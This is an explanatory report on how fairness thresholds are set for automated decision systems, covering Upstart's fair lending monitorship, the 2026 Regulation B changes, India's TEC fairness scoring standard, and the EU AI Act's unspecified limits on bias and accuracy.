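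SMD = (the group's average rate − the comparison group's average rate) ÷ the standard deviation across all applicants

The monitor searched for alternative models only if a disparity was both statistically significant at the 5% level and practically significant, defined as a ratio below 0.90 or an SMD above 0.30. In the first section's example, with a ratio of 0.84, the monitor would search for a better model, while an auditor who used the four-fifths rule would stop. If interest rates had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, an SMD limit of 0.30 would allow an average gap of 2.4 points, or $240 a year on a balance of $10,000.

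The monitor gave several reasons for 0.90. It said that many financial institutions already used these limits internally, but cited only its own experience. It also wanted to trigger searches more often than the four-fifths rule would. Its most substantial reason was that a lender can change the inputs of an automated model and predict fairly precisely how accuracy and disparities will change. An employer would find it much harder to predict whether a different hiring test would be valid or fairer, so it makes sense to wait for a larger disparity before asking for a different test. This explains why a lender's tolerance should be stricter than 0.8, but not why it should be 0.90 rather than 0.85 or 0.95.

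The monitor also needed a practical limit when it compared models. In its hypothetical example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If any significant worsening ruled out a model, Black applicants would lose a large improvement because of a tiny change for women. With a limit of 0.90, the alternative is acceptable because the ratio for women stays above the limit. But a strict limit can also block improvements. The monitor would reject a model that lowered the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to 0.89, however much it helped Black applicants, whereas an auditor with a limit of 0.80 could accept it.

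The monitor gave every applicant the same loan amount and term so that differences in these could not affect the results, but it did not control for measures of creditworthiness. It reasoned that although a credit score may be a legitimate factor, another score might work as well with less disparity, and controlling for the first would hide this.

Upstart estimated race from surnames and addresses. The monitor weighted each person by the resulting probabilities, so someone with an even chance of being Black or white counted half toward each group. This avoided the kind of cut-off that had a large effect in the tests of Meta's system.

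### What the tests found

| Group | Approvals, early 2021 | Approvals, early 2022 | Interest rates, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Ratio below 0.90 | Ratio below 0.90 | Disadvantage within the limit |
| Hispanic applicants | No disadvantage | Disadvantage within the limit | Disadvantage within the limit |
| Women | Disadvantage within the limit | Disadvantage within the limit | Disadvantage within the limit |
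| Asian and Pacific Islander applicants | No disadvantage | None reported | No disadvantage |
| Applicants aged 62 or over | No disadvantage | None reported | No disadvantage |

The monitor calculated the 2021 results, and Upstart reported those for 2022. Only approvals for Black applicants crossed a limit. Because the exact ratios are confidential, the public can't tell whether the model would also have failed the four-fifths rule.

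The results also depend on which bank makes the loan. A bank that allows only low interest rates will reject applicants with high predicted risk, while one that allows high rates will approve many of them and charge them more. The same model can therefore produce a disparity in approvals at one bank and in prices at another. The monitor used the partner bank with the highest maximum rate, so the approval gap may be wider at the other partner banks.

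National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes the company calling the gap for Black applicants an "industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequities. The monitor also said that such disparities were common in credit models and did not prove a legal violation. But under the monitor's method, Upstart now had to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

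### The search for another model

Upstart's system works in three stages. A machine learning model predicts whether each applicant will default or repay early, a pricing engine turns the predictions into an interest rate, and the system rejects anyone whose rate is above every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor searched for alternatives to the first stage:

1. It built a copy of the prediction model.
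2. It tried many combinations of the model's variables, leaving out different ones each time.
3. It adjusted the settings that control how the model learns, and retrained the model for each combination.
4. It calculated the accuracy and disparities of each new model.
5. It retrained promising candidates in Upstart's own systems and ran their predictions through the pricing and approval stages.

The candidates did not use race as a variable. The monitor used estimated race only to compare the models' effects and guide the search.

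A candidate then had to pass ordinary reliability checks and could not be meaningfully less accurate than the current model. It also could not push another group past a practical limit, significantly worsen a disparity already past one, or meaningfully reduce accuracy for another group. If several candidates qualified, the monitor might choose the one that most reduced the total shortfall, which is the number of extra approvals the affected groups would receive if they had the comparison groups' approval rates.

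The condition on accuracy by group addresses a problem that approval rates may not reveal. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair lending tests have focused too narrowly on approval and interest rates and overlooked differences in how well models predict creditworthiness. Upstart separately tests whether its model overestimates the default risk of a protected group. It also agreed to search for alternatives if the model passes that test but has a ratio below 0.90.

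### How much accuracy to give up

In 2021 the monitor was not ready to say how much less accurate an alternative model could be. It proposed an answer in its third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022).

Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score that covers both default and early repayment. Lower scores are better. To estimate the score, Upstart divides its past loans into equal parts called folds, trains the model on all but one fold, and tests it on the remaining one. It repeats this for every fold. The error differs from fold to fold, so the average is uncertain. With five folds, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the current model. Under the usual assumptions, a new set of loans would give an average within 10 points of the first about 68% of the time, and within 20 points about 95% of the time.

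The monitor decided that an alternative was accurate enough if its average error was within the 68% range. When Upstart adopts a model, it accepts that the error could fall anywhere in that range, so the monitor thought Upstart would struggle to argue that an alternative within it could not meet its needs. The monitor compared this to hiring, where courts have let employers treat test scores as equal if they differ by less than the test's margin of error. It rejected the 95% range because the alternative's own performance is also uncertain, which makes a wide range harder to defend.

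Most of the candidates increased the error by more than 20 points or did not improve the approval ratios. The monitor focused on two that did better, Model 2 and Model 4:

| Increase in error allowed | Basis | Model 2 (+4.8 points) | Model 4 (+15.3 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loss of accuracy | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 68% range with 15 folds | Pass | Fail |
| 10 | 68% range with 5 folds | Pass | Fail |
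| 20 | 95% range with 5 folds | Pass | Pass |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. But the monitor credited only Model 4 with bringing every group to at least 0.90, which implies that Black applicants remained below that limit under Model 2. The amount of accuracy a lender may lose therefore affects whether it can meet the limit on disparity. If Upstart may lose no accuracy, it keeps its current model. With a tolerance of 5 or 10 points, it can reduce the disparity, but probably not enough to reach 0.90. Only the 20-point tolerance would let it choose a model that meets the limit.

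The monitor also estimated what each model would do to the business:

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Partners' annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Upstart earns a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, so it would gain directly from either model, while its partners would bear the losses. However, the profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right and leave out the people it rejects who would have repaid. The monitor found that the current model overestimated defaults, so the real losses could be smaller.

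Model 2 predicted default about as well as the current model at every level of risk, which suggests that most of the lost accuracy was in predicting early repayment. Model 4 would reject fewer people who would repay but accept more who would default, which could harm some of the borrowers it was meant to help.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions.

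### Why the two sides disagreed

The disagreement is partly about which uncertainty to measure. These invented error scores give the same averages and standard error as in the monitor's analysis, if the current model's average error is 1,000:

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 975 | 994 | 1,005 | 1,015 | 1,035 | 1,004.8 |
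| Difference | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |

The monitor accepts the alternative because its average, 1,004.8, falls within the current model's range of 990 to 1,010. Upstart compares the models fold by fold. The alternative is worse in every fold, by almost the same amount, so the difference is statistically significant and Upstart rejects the alternative.

Upstart is right that the alternative in this example is less accurate. The errors vary mainly because some folds are harder to predict, which affects both models equally. The company also argued that its business depends on predicting as accurately as possible, because the lenders and investors who fund it are highly sensitive to errors. It said the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy too much.

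The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice. To test this, it trained two simplified models, one less discriminatory than the other, on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This is useful evidence that a small lead during development may not last, but the test covers only one later quarter. The 2019 loans were also not a fully independent test, because the monitor used data up to early 2021 to choose which variables to remove.

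Another weakness of the monitor's range is that it depends on the number of folds. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of folds, so it shrinks as folds are added. The monitor calculated a range of about 5 points for Upstart's 15 folds, but thought this was probably too narrow because the folds were not independent. With about 22 independent folds, the range would drop below 4.8 points and Model 2 would fail, even though neither model had changed.

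Upstart's approach has the opposite problem, because with enough data it would reject an alternative for even a trivial loss of accuracy. Neither method measures how much the loss would cost. For its own updates, Upstart usually wants an improvement of at least 1 point before it replaces a model. If it applied that limit to alternatives, it would ignore losses of less than a point, but Model 2's loss of 4.8 points would still be too large.

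Some other lenders set a fixed limit. According to Relman Colfax, a lender might reject an alternative model if a standard accuracy measure falls by more than 5%, so it could replace a model scoring 40 with one scoring 38 but not 37. Some lenders use the same limit to decide when an existing model needs rebuilding. A shared limit is easier to defend than one set only for fairness tests, because a lender that tolerates a 5% decline in everyday use can't easily claim that the same decline is unacceptable when it reduces a disparity.

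### How the monitorship ended

The parties never resolved the dispute. In its fourth and final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, wrote that Upstart had adopted nearly all of its recommendations but not the accuracy tolerance. It warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model, and that an elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Alternatives often score slightly worse because developers build the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure.

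The monitor conceded that a court might agree with Upstart and that its own estimates of the business effects were mixed. Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

Upstart also adopted the 0.90 limit only in part. It had developed a new way to search for alternatives, in which a second model detects disparities and feeds what it finds back to the first model during training. Upstart planned to use this method only when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operating costs, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new method, if it worked, whenever the ratio was below 0.90.

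Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme, which lets lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups, to help underserved applicants. It would have offered some applicants lower rates based on their neighbourhoods. The monitor and the two organisations declined to collaborate on the programme or endorse it, but took no view on its merits.

### What US lending regulators have said

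Two federal laws cover discrimination in lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for credit generally and the Fair Housing Act for home loans. Regulators long interpreted both to cover disparate impact, using the same three-step test as in employment cases, but they never set a required impact ratio or a maximum loss of accuracy.

Regulators describe an acceptable alternative in different ways. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a less discriminatory method had to "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". Bank examiners' procedures from 2009 referred to an alternative that is "approximately equally effective". In a 2013 rule on housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development declined to require equal effectiveness and required only that another practice could serve the lender's interests. The first two phrases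 leave room for a small loss of accuracy, and the housing rule perhaps for a larger one, but none settles whether a loss of 4.8 points is too much.

In a 2020 letter, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, gave Upstart some protection from enforcement and required it to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models that met "legitimate business needs". In 2023 the head of the bureau's fair lending office called rigorous searches for such models a critical part of compliance. In its final report, the monitor asked regulators to go further and explain how lenders should assess and adopt alternatives.

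The CFPB has since moved in the other direction. It proposed changes to Regulation B on 13 November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The rule, which took effect on 21 July, removes the "effects test" that had been in the regulation since 1977 and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, mostly opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

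Under this interpretation, a lender whose model has a low impact ratio no longer has to justify it or look for an alternative under that Act. Each company sets its own tolerance for disparities or lost accuracy. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

The alternative that Upstart had proposed is also more restricted now. The April rule restricts special purpose credit programmes at for-profit lenders, and in August seven federal agencies withdrew guidance encouraging such programmes, according to Volkova (2026) in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

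Courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which had helped appoint Upstart's monitor, is one of the organisations representing them. Theirs was the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the rule does not change. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact.

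## India's fairness standard and its composite score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) sets technical standards for the country's telecoms sector. On 7 July 2023 it introduced a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, according to OpenGov Asia. The standard combines several fairness metrics into one score, whereas Upstart's monitor had separate limits for approvals, interest rates and accuracy.

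### Three steps and an open threshold

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe the procedure. Two of the three work at TEC. An assessment has three steps:

1. Answer a questionnaire about the system's data, design and operating conditions, which rates the risk of bias as high, medium or low.
2. Choose fairness metrics that suit the system's use, such as the parity difference or the equal-opportunity difference, and set a threshold for each.
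3. Test the system in various scenarios for disparities by characteristics such as race, gender and age.

The standard focuses on data in tables and on models trained with labelled examples, so it suits a credit-scoring model better than a chatbot.

Whoever carries out the assessment appears to choose the threshold. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the second step as "helping developers set benchmarks for testing". *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a government-funded web tool that takes users through all three steps. Users specify the metrics and thresholds themselves, and can set different ones for different sectors, such as healthcare and recruitment. Neither paper gives a default threshold or a procedure for a sector that has no threshold of its own, so a developer there could apparently borrow one from another field,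 as insurers in New York can.

The risk rating also influences the threshold, because it helps determine what test data an assessor needs and how much risk is acceptable. Nishpaksh's questionnaire covers seven areas, from data to human oversight, and scores each from 1 to 5. The lowest risk rating is for developers who have dealt with bias at every stage. If a low rating leads to a looser threshold, a developer that assesses itself can help set its own pass mark by answering generously.

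The requirements for a certificate are less clear. Agarwal and Nene mention a template for reporting the results but no minimum score, and they describe India's certification system as still "evolving". They consider self-certification insufficient without outside oversight. One proposal is for universities to run voluntary assessment labs, since universities are less likely than companies to have conflicts of interest.

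Buyers could still make a voluntary score a condition of purchase. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022), an earlier proposal, suggests that agencies buying AI systems could ask for benchmarks and ratings as eligibility criteria. A government department that did so would have to choose the minimum rating.

### What the industry said about the draft

TEC published a draft of the standard in December 2022. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Workday, thought it too prescriptive (BSA, 2023). BSA said the draft accepted that the right metric depends on context but still prescribed how to score and test for bias. It wanted the standard to apply only to high-risk systems.

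BSA also wanted developers to assess themselves. It argued that AI auditors had no professional body to train or govern them, that the quality of audits would probably depend on their price, and that outside firms might misuse sensitive data. The draft allowed for regulators in some sectors to require certificates from outside auditors, which BSA said would undermine a voluntary framework. BSA's members sell AI systems and would benefit from self-assessment. Its complaint about uneven audits is reasonable, but results would hardly be more consistent if each developer chose its own threshold and assessed itself against it.

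India's technology industry association, nasscom (2023), was more supportive and agreed that the industry needed uniform metrics. Its main concern was that the draft might not work in every sector, because fairness differs between them. It asked TEC to test the draft with the telecoms, securities and banking regulators, and on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which processes airport passengers. Such trials would be an obvious way to find thresholds for sectors that have none.

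The association also asked TEC to remove notes beside the risk checklist that might prejudice an auditor, and to consider labelling products by their fairness score. Most people who saw such a label would know nothing else about the product's fairness, so it matters what the score leaves out.

### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

The two composite scores are older than the standard. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, proposed them so that auditors could compare systems on a single scale. The Bias Index covers one protected characteristic, such as sex:

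BI = √[((M₁ − M₁′)² + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ′)²) ÷ n]

Here M is the measured value of a metric, M′ is its ideal value (0 for a difference, 1 for a ratio) and n is the number of metrics. The Fairness Score then combines the indexes for all m characteristics:

FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + … + BIₘ²) ÷ m]

A perfectly even-handed system has a Bias Index of 0 for every characteristic and a Fairness Score of 1.

The 2022 paper recommends a tolerance of ±10%, which an auditor can narrow or widen to suit the use. On that basis, it treats a Bias Index of up to 0.1 as unbiased and a Fairness Score of at least 0.9 as fair. It compares this tolerance with the four-fifths rule, which it reads as a tolerance of 20%, but doesn't explain why its own is half as wide.

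A limit of 0.1 on the composite is much looser than the same limit on each metric. If four of five metrics are perfect, the fifth can be off by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, before the Bias Index exceeds 0.1. With three characteristics and five metrics for each, a single metric can be off by 0.1 × √15, or about 0.39, if the rest are perfect. A system with an impact ratio of 0.61 for one group could therefore score 0.9 and pass. This is an extreme case, because a ratio that low usually comes with other disparities.

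Less extreme cases appear in the paper's own experiments. In one, the researchers trained a model on German credit records after balancing the favourable outcomes between men and women:

| Metric | Measured value | Squared distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Parity difference in the training data | 0 | 0 |
| Impact ratio in the training data | 1 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | −0.089 | 0.0079 |
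| Difference in false positive rates | 0.167 | 0.0279 |
| Average odds difference | −0.039 | 0.0015 |

The squared distances add up to 0.0373. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.086, so the model passes with a Fairness Score of 0.914. Yet among people who were bad credit risks, the model wrongly rated men as good risks 16.7 percentage points more often than women, well outside the 10% band. The test set was a small share of the data, so chance may account for some of that gap, but the model would get the same passing score if the whole gap were real.

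The first two rows obscure much of the model's bias. They describe the training data, which the researchers had just balanced, so both were bound to be perfect. Using only the three rows that describe the model's decisions, the Bias Index is 0.112 and the model fails. The last row also understates the bias, because it averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, which have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

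The same thing happens across characteristics. A model trained on US census data to predict high incomes had a Bias Index of 0.165 for race, 0.069 for sex and 0.063 for marital status. The impact ratio for race in its training data was only 0.67, but the Fairness Score was 0.891, just short of a pass. Adding a fourth characteristic with no disparity would raise the score to 0.905. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could choose characteristics or comparison groups to get a favourable result, and they leave the problem to later research.

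Their certification procedure offers some protection, because the auditor also plots each metric and checks whether it is inside the band. But it doesn't specify what happens when one metric is outside the band and the composite passes. The researchers also don't always follow the composite. They found no significant bias in a set of health insurance customers, although its Fairness Score was 0.888 and its impact ratio was 0.75. Requiring every metric to pass as well as the composite would settle such conflicts, but more systems would fail.

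The procedure also allows certification when a developer withholds the training data, but the certificate must state that the auditor did not check the data. The paper recommends periodic recertification because a system can change as it learns.

### A "fair" model as the yardstick

The ideal values matter as much as the averaging. Prakash and colleagues give the same formula for the Bias Index in their account of Nishpaksh, but they define M′ as the value measured in a "baseline fair model", not the ideal value. Their definition differs from the one in the 2022 paper they cite for the formula and in the TEC staff's account of the standard, although Avinash Agarwal is an author of all three documents.

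They tried the tool on COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. They trained three models. One had constraints meant to equalise the groups' rates, one used race-related features without constraints, and one used gender-related features without constraints. The first five rows below are their results. The last two apply the Bias Index formula to those results with each kind of reference:

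| | "Fair" model | "Racial bias" model | "Gender bias" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of rates, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal-opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |
| Bias Index, measured from zero | 0.378 | 0.182 | 0.414 |
| Bias Index, measured from the "fair" model | 0 | 0.196 | 0.761 |

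The "fair" model has about twice the Bias Index of the "racial bias" model when both are measured from zero, but the order reverses when the "fair" model is the baseline. The "fair" model then scores 0 because it is compared with itself, and it would do so however biased it was. The "racial bias" model is closer to parity on all five metrics, but the formula squares the differences, so it counts an improvement as bias. With the same baseline, a model with no disparities would get a Bias Index of 0.378, which is higher than the "racial bias" model's.

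Prakash and colleagues' figures for the "fair" model contradict their statement that it is close to ideal parity. The difference and the ratio together imply that the model predicts the outcome coded 1 for about 44% of one group and 25% of the other, compared with about 39% and 29% for the "racial bias" model.

The table doesn't name the characteristic that each column measures, and the signs of the gaps are consistent with two readings. In the COMPAS records, men reoffend more often than women, and non-white defendants more often than white ones. In the paper's definitions, a prediction of 1 is favourable, so the positive gaps in the first two columns suggest race and the negative gaps in the third suggest sex. But in the description of the data, 1 means reoffending, which would make the first two columns sex and the third race.

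On either reading, the first two columns probably describe the same characteristic, so they can be compared. If 1 is the favourable prediction, the impact ratio is 0.57 for the "fair" model and 0.73 for the "racial bias" model. If 1 means reoffending, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.85, and only the "racial bias" model satisfies the four-fifths rule. The third column probably describes the other characteristic, so its index of 0.761 has no clear meaning, because it compares a racial gap with a gap between the sexes.

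The equalised odds row also contains an error. The paper defines this metric as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the other rows imply values of 0.352, 0.148 and 0.546. With these corrections, the ranking of the first two models still reverses, as they score 0.40 and 0.19 when measured from zero but 0 and 0.21 when measured from the "fair" model.

Even with a reference of zero, the result depends on which group's rate is the numerator of the ratio. The 2022 paper divides the disadvantaged group's rate by the advantaged group's, while Prakash and colleagues do the opposite. Inverting the ratio for the "gender bias" model would raise its Bias Index from 0.41 to 1.07 and make a Fairness Score based on gender alone negative.

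An existing model can be a sensible reference for judging whether a new version is better, as in Upstart's search for a less discriminatory alternative. But the comparison has to record the direction of the change, and it can't establish that either version is fair.

### Extending the standard beyond tables

In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues proposed extending the standard to images, unstructured text and large language models. For images, an assessor could record visible attributes such as age and gender in a table and check whether each group is adequately represented. The assessor could also test a model on images from a different collection, or use maps that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

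For text, one option is the Word Embedding Association Test, which checks whether a model places words such as "engineer" closer to male words than to female ones. A related test does this for whole sentences. Another option is to swap "he" and "she" in the test data and check whether the model performs equally well. Suggested tests for language models include comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and checking the text it writes for stereotypes or a more negative tone towards some groups.

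The proposals set no thresholds for these measurement methods and don't explain how the results would enter the Bias Index, which gives a distance of 0.1 the same weight on every metric. The word association test usually reports an effect size between −2 and 2. If the other four metrics were perfect, an effect size of 0.5 would produce a Bias Index of 0.22, a clear fail, while a 5-percentage-point gap in selection rates would produce 0.02.

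The problem could reach beyond India. Agarwal and Nene report that a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, has listed both composite scores in a draft on evaluating conversational AI.

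## The EU AI Act, which requires bias checks but gives no limit

India's standard is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies to check for bias if they provide high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The Act doesn't specify a metric or an acceptable level of disparity. It leaves the technical detail to European standards, and the standard on bias was still a draft in November 2026.

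### What providers must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses it. Most duties on bias fall on providers. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, goes through them article by article:

| Provision | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
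| Article 10(2)(f) | Examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to cause harm or unlawful discrimination | What counts as a bias and how to measure it |
| Article 10(2)(g) | Take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases | How far to reduce them |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the metrics used for accuracy and for potentially discriminatory impacts | Which metrics to use and what values are good enough |
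| Article 15(4) | If the system keeps learning after release, reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs feed back into it | How much bias may remain |

The Act doesn't define "bias" either. Meding notes that people can exploit this kind of freedom by picking whichever fairness metric makes their system look best.

Article 10 also covers a system's input data rather than its decisions, so on a strict reading a provider could comply with it without comparing two groups' selection rates. In practice that reading may be too narrow, because Article 9 covers risks to fundamental rights whatever their source, and a provider can hardly document discriminatory impacts without looking at the system's outputs. Even if a provider calculates an impact ratio, though, the Act gives no value to compare it with.

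Some deployers must themselves assess how a system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Mittelstadt (2024) explains in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for national equality bodies, that this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. Most private employers are exempt.

None of the duties in the table applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products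 that already have their own safety rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives late standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission had wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text sets fixed dates. If the bias standard is not ready by December 2027, providers will have to comply without it.

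The Omnibus also makes disparities easier to measure. Its new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also covers deployers and other AI systems, and providers can already use it to prepare. They may therefore not have to estimate race from names and addresses, which Colorado's draft would have required, but they still need to obtain the data.

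### How a standard becomes a way to comply

The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, and their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality and accuracy.

A standard becomes "harmonised" when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows it, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Providers may show compliance in another way, but they have to work out for themselves what the Act requires. Mittelstadt calls harmonised standards the easiest path to compliance, so a tolerance set in one would probably become the normal pass mark, even though following it would be voluntary.

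National bodies vote and comment on each draft in a public enquiry. The enquiry for the quality management standard ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and 17 partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft approved in its enquiry could skip the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry could then affect only the next version. If the bias standard takes that route, an equality body that objects to a missing or lenient limit can't change the first edition.

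The quality management standard passed its approval vote in June 2026, but iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), still lists it as "Not Harmonized". Following the standard therefore does not yet create the presumption of conformity.

Most providers assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to approve their tolerance before the system goes on sale. Some systems instead need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated. Market surveillance authorities in each country can check systems once they are on sale and impose fines of up to €15 million. Equality bodies named by their governments can demand the provider's documentation under Article 77. If the documentation is not enough to investigate possible discrimination, they can ask the market surveillance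 authority to arrange tests.

### The draft standard on bias

The draft is prEN 18283. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists an English version dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design, so it is broader than a strict reading of Article 10.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* gives the standard's scope, which includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording gives companies a say in what counts as a problem. Mittelstadt describes a CV-screening system that has learned to mark down people with career breaks, which puts parents who took leave at a disadvantage. The provider would probably call this unwanted. But if an employer had specified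 continuous experience, the same effect might look intended, although a court could still find it discriminatory.

The scope gives no metric or numerical limit, but it is only a short summary, so the draft itself may include them. DIN sells the draft, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that work in progress is confidential.

A related draft on risk management makes a general limit seem unlikely. The draft was finished in December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary published by BSI, the British standards body. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination. Mittelstadt also expected the standards to offer ways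 to measure bias without specifying which disparities are acceptable.

### Why standards bodies avoid a number

One difficulty in setting a limit is that high-risk systems have many different uses. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, warn that CEN and CENELEC could produce standards too vague to help anyone or too prescriptive to suit different systems. For example, a limit of 5 percentage points means little for a job that only 5% of applicants get, as the first section showed. This is a good argument against a single limit for all high-risk systems, but a weaker one against a limit for consumer credit alone.

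Experts also disagree about which metric to limit. Some fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible, so a system usually can't satisfy them all. In the first section's example, the two groups had equal true positive rates but an 8-point gap in selection rates. A committee would have to choose between those metrics before discussing a tolerance, and the choice depends on what its members think fairness requires.

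Setting a limit is therefore a political decision, which standards bodies are badly placed to make. Mittelstadt points out that manufacturers play a central role in these bodies, while civil society groups often lack the money and staff to take part. According to Davis and Schmidt, standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but they may wait forever if they need everyone affected to agree. The Commission has told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights. These experts can improve the drafting, but they have no more of a mandate than engineers to decide how much inequality the public should accept.

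Standards bodies have usually dealt with this by adopting what has already been agreed in laws, court rulings and international frameworks. Mittelstadt gives the example of ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. This approach can't supply a limit for bias, because neither the AI Act nor EU case law contains a number.

### The same gap for accuracy

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", but again gives no figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines what a provider must decide before claiming to meet this requirement. Its example is a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of moles.

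The provider first has to choose a metric. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 moles are malignant. A system that calls every mole harmless is right 99.8% of the time, but its recall, the share of melanomas it finds, is zero. Recall alone is no better as a metric, because a system that flags every mole gets a perfect score. So the provider has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more cancer, and then choose test data that represent the patients who will use the system.

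The provider can set a pass mark only after that, and the mark depends on the system's role. If the system replaces check-ups by dermatologists, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should outperform them. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower score may be enough. They expect the standard on accuracy to prescribe a procedure and leave these choices to providers. They also want providers to document their reasons. The Act tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, but it is unclear whether anyone is developing them.

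The two gaps overlap because Annex IV requires providers to report accuracy for specific groups. Suppose the system finds 90% of melanomas in patients with lighter skin and 75% in patients with darker skin. The provider must report both figures but decides for itself whether the difference is acceptable.

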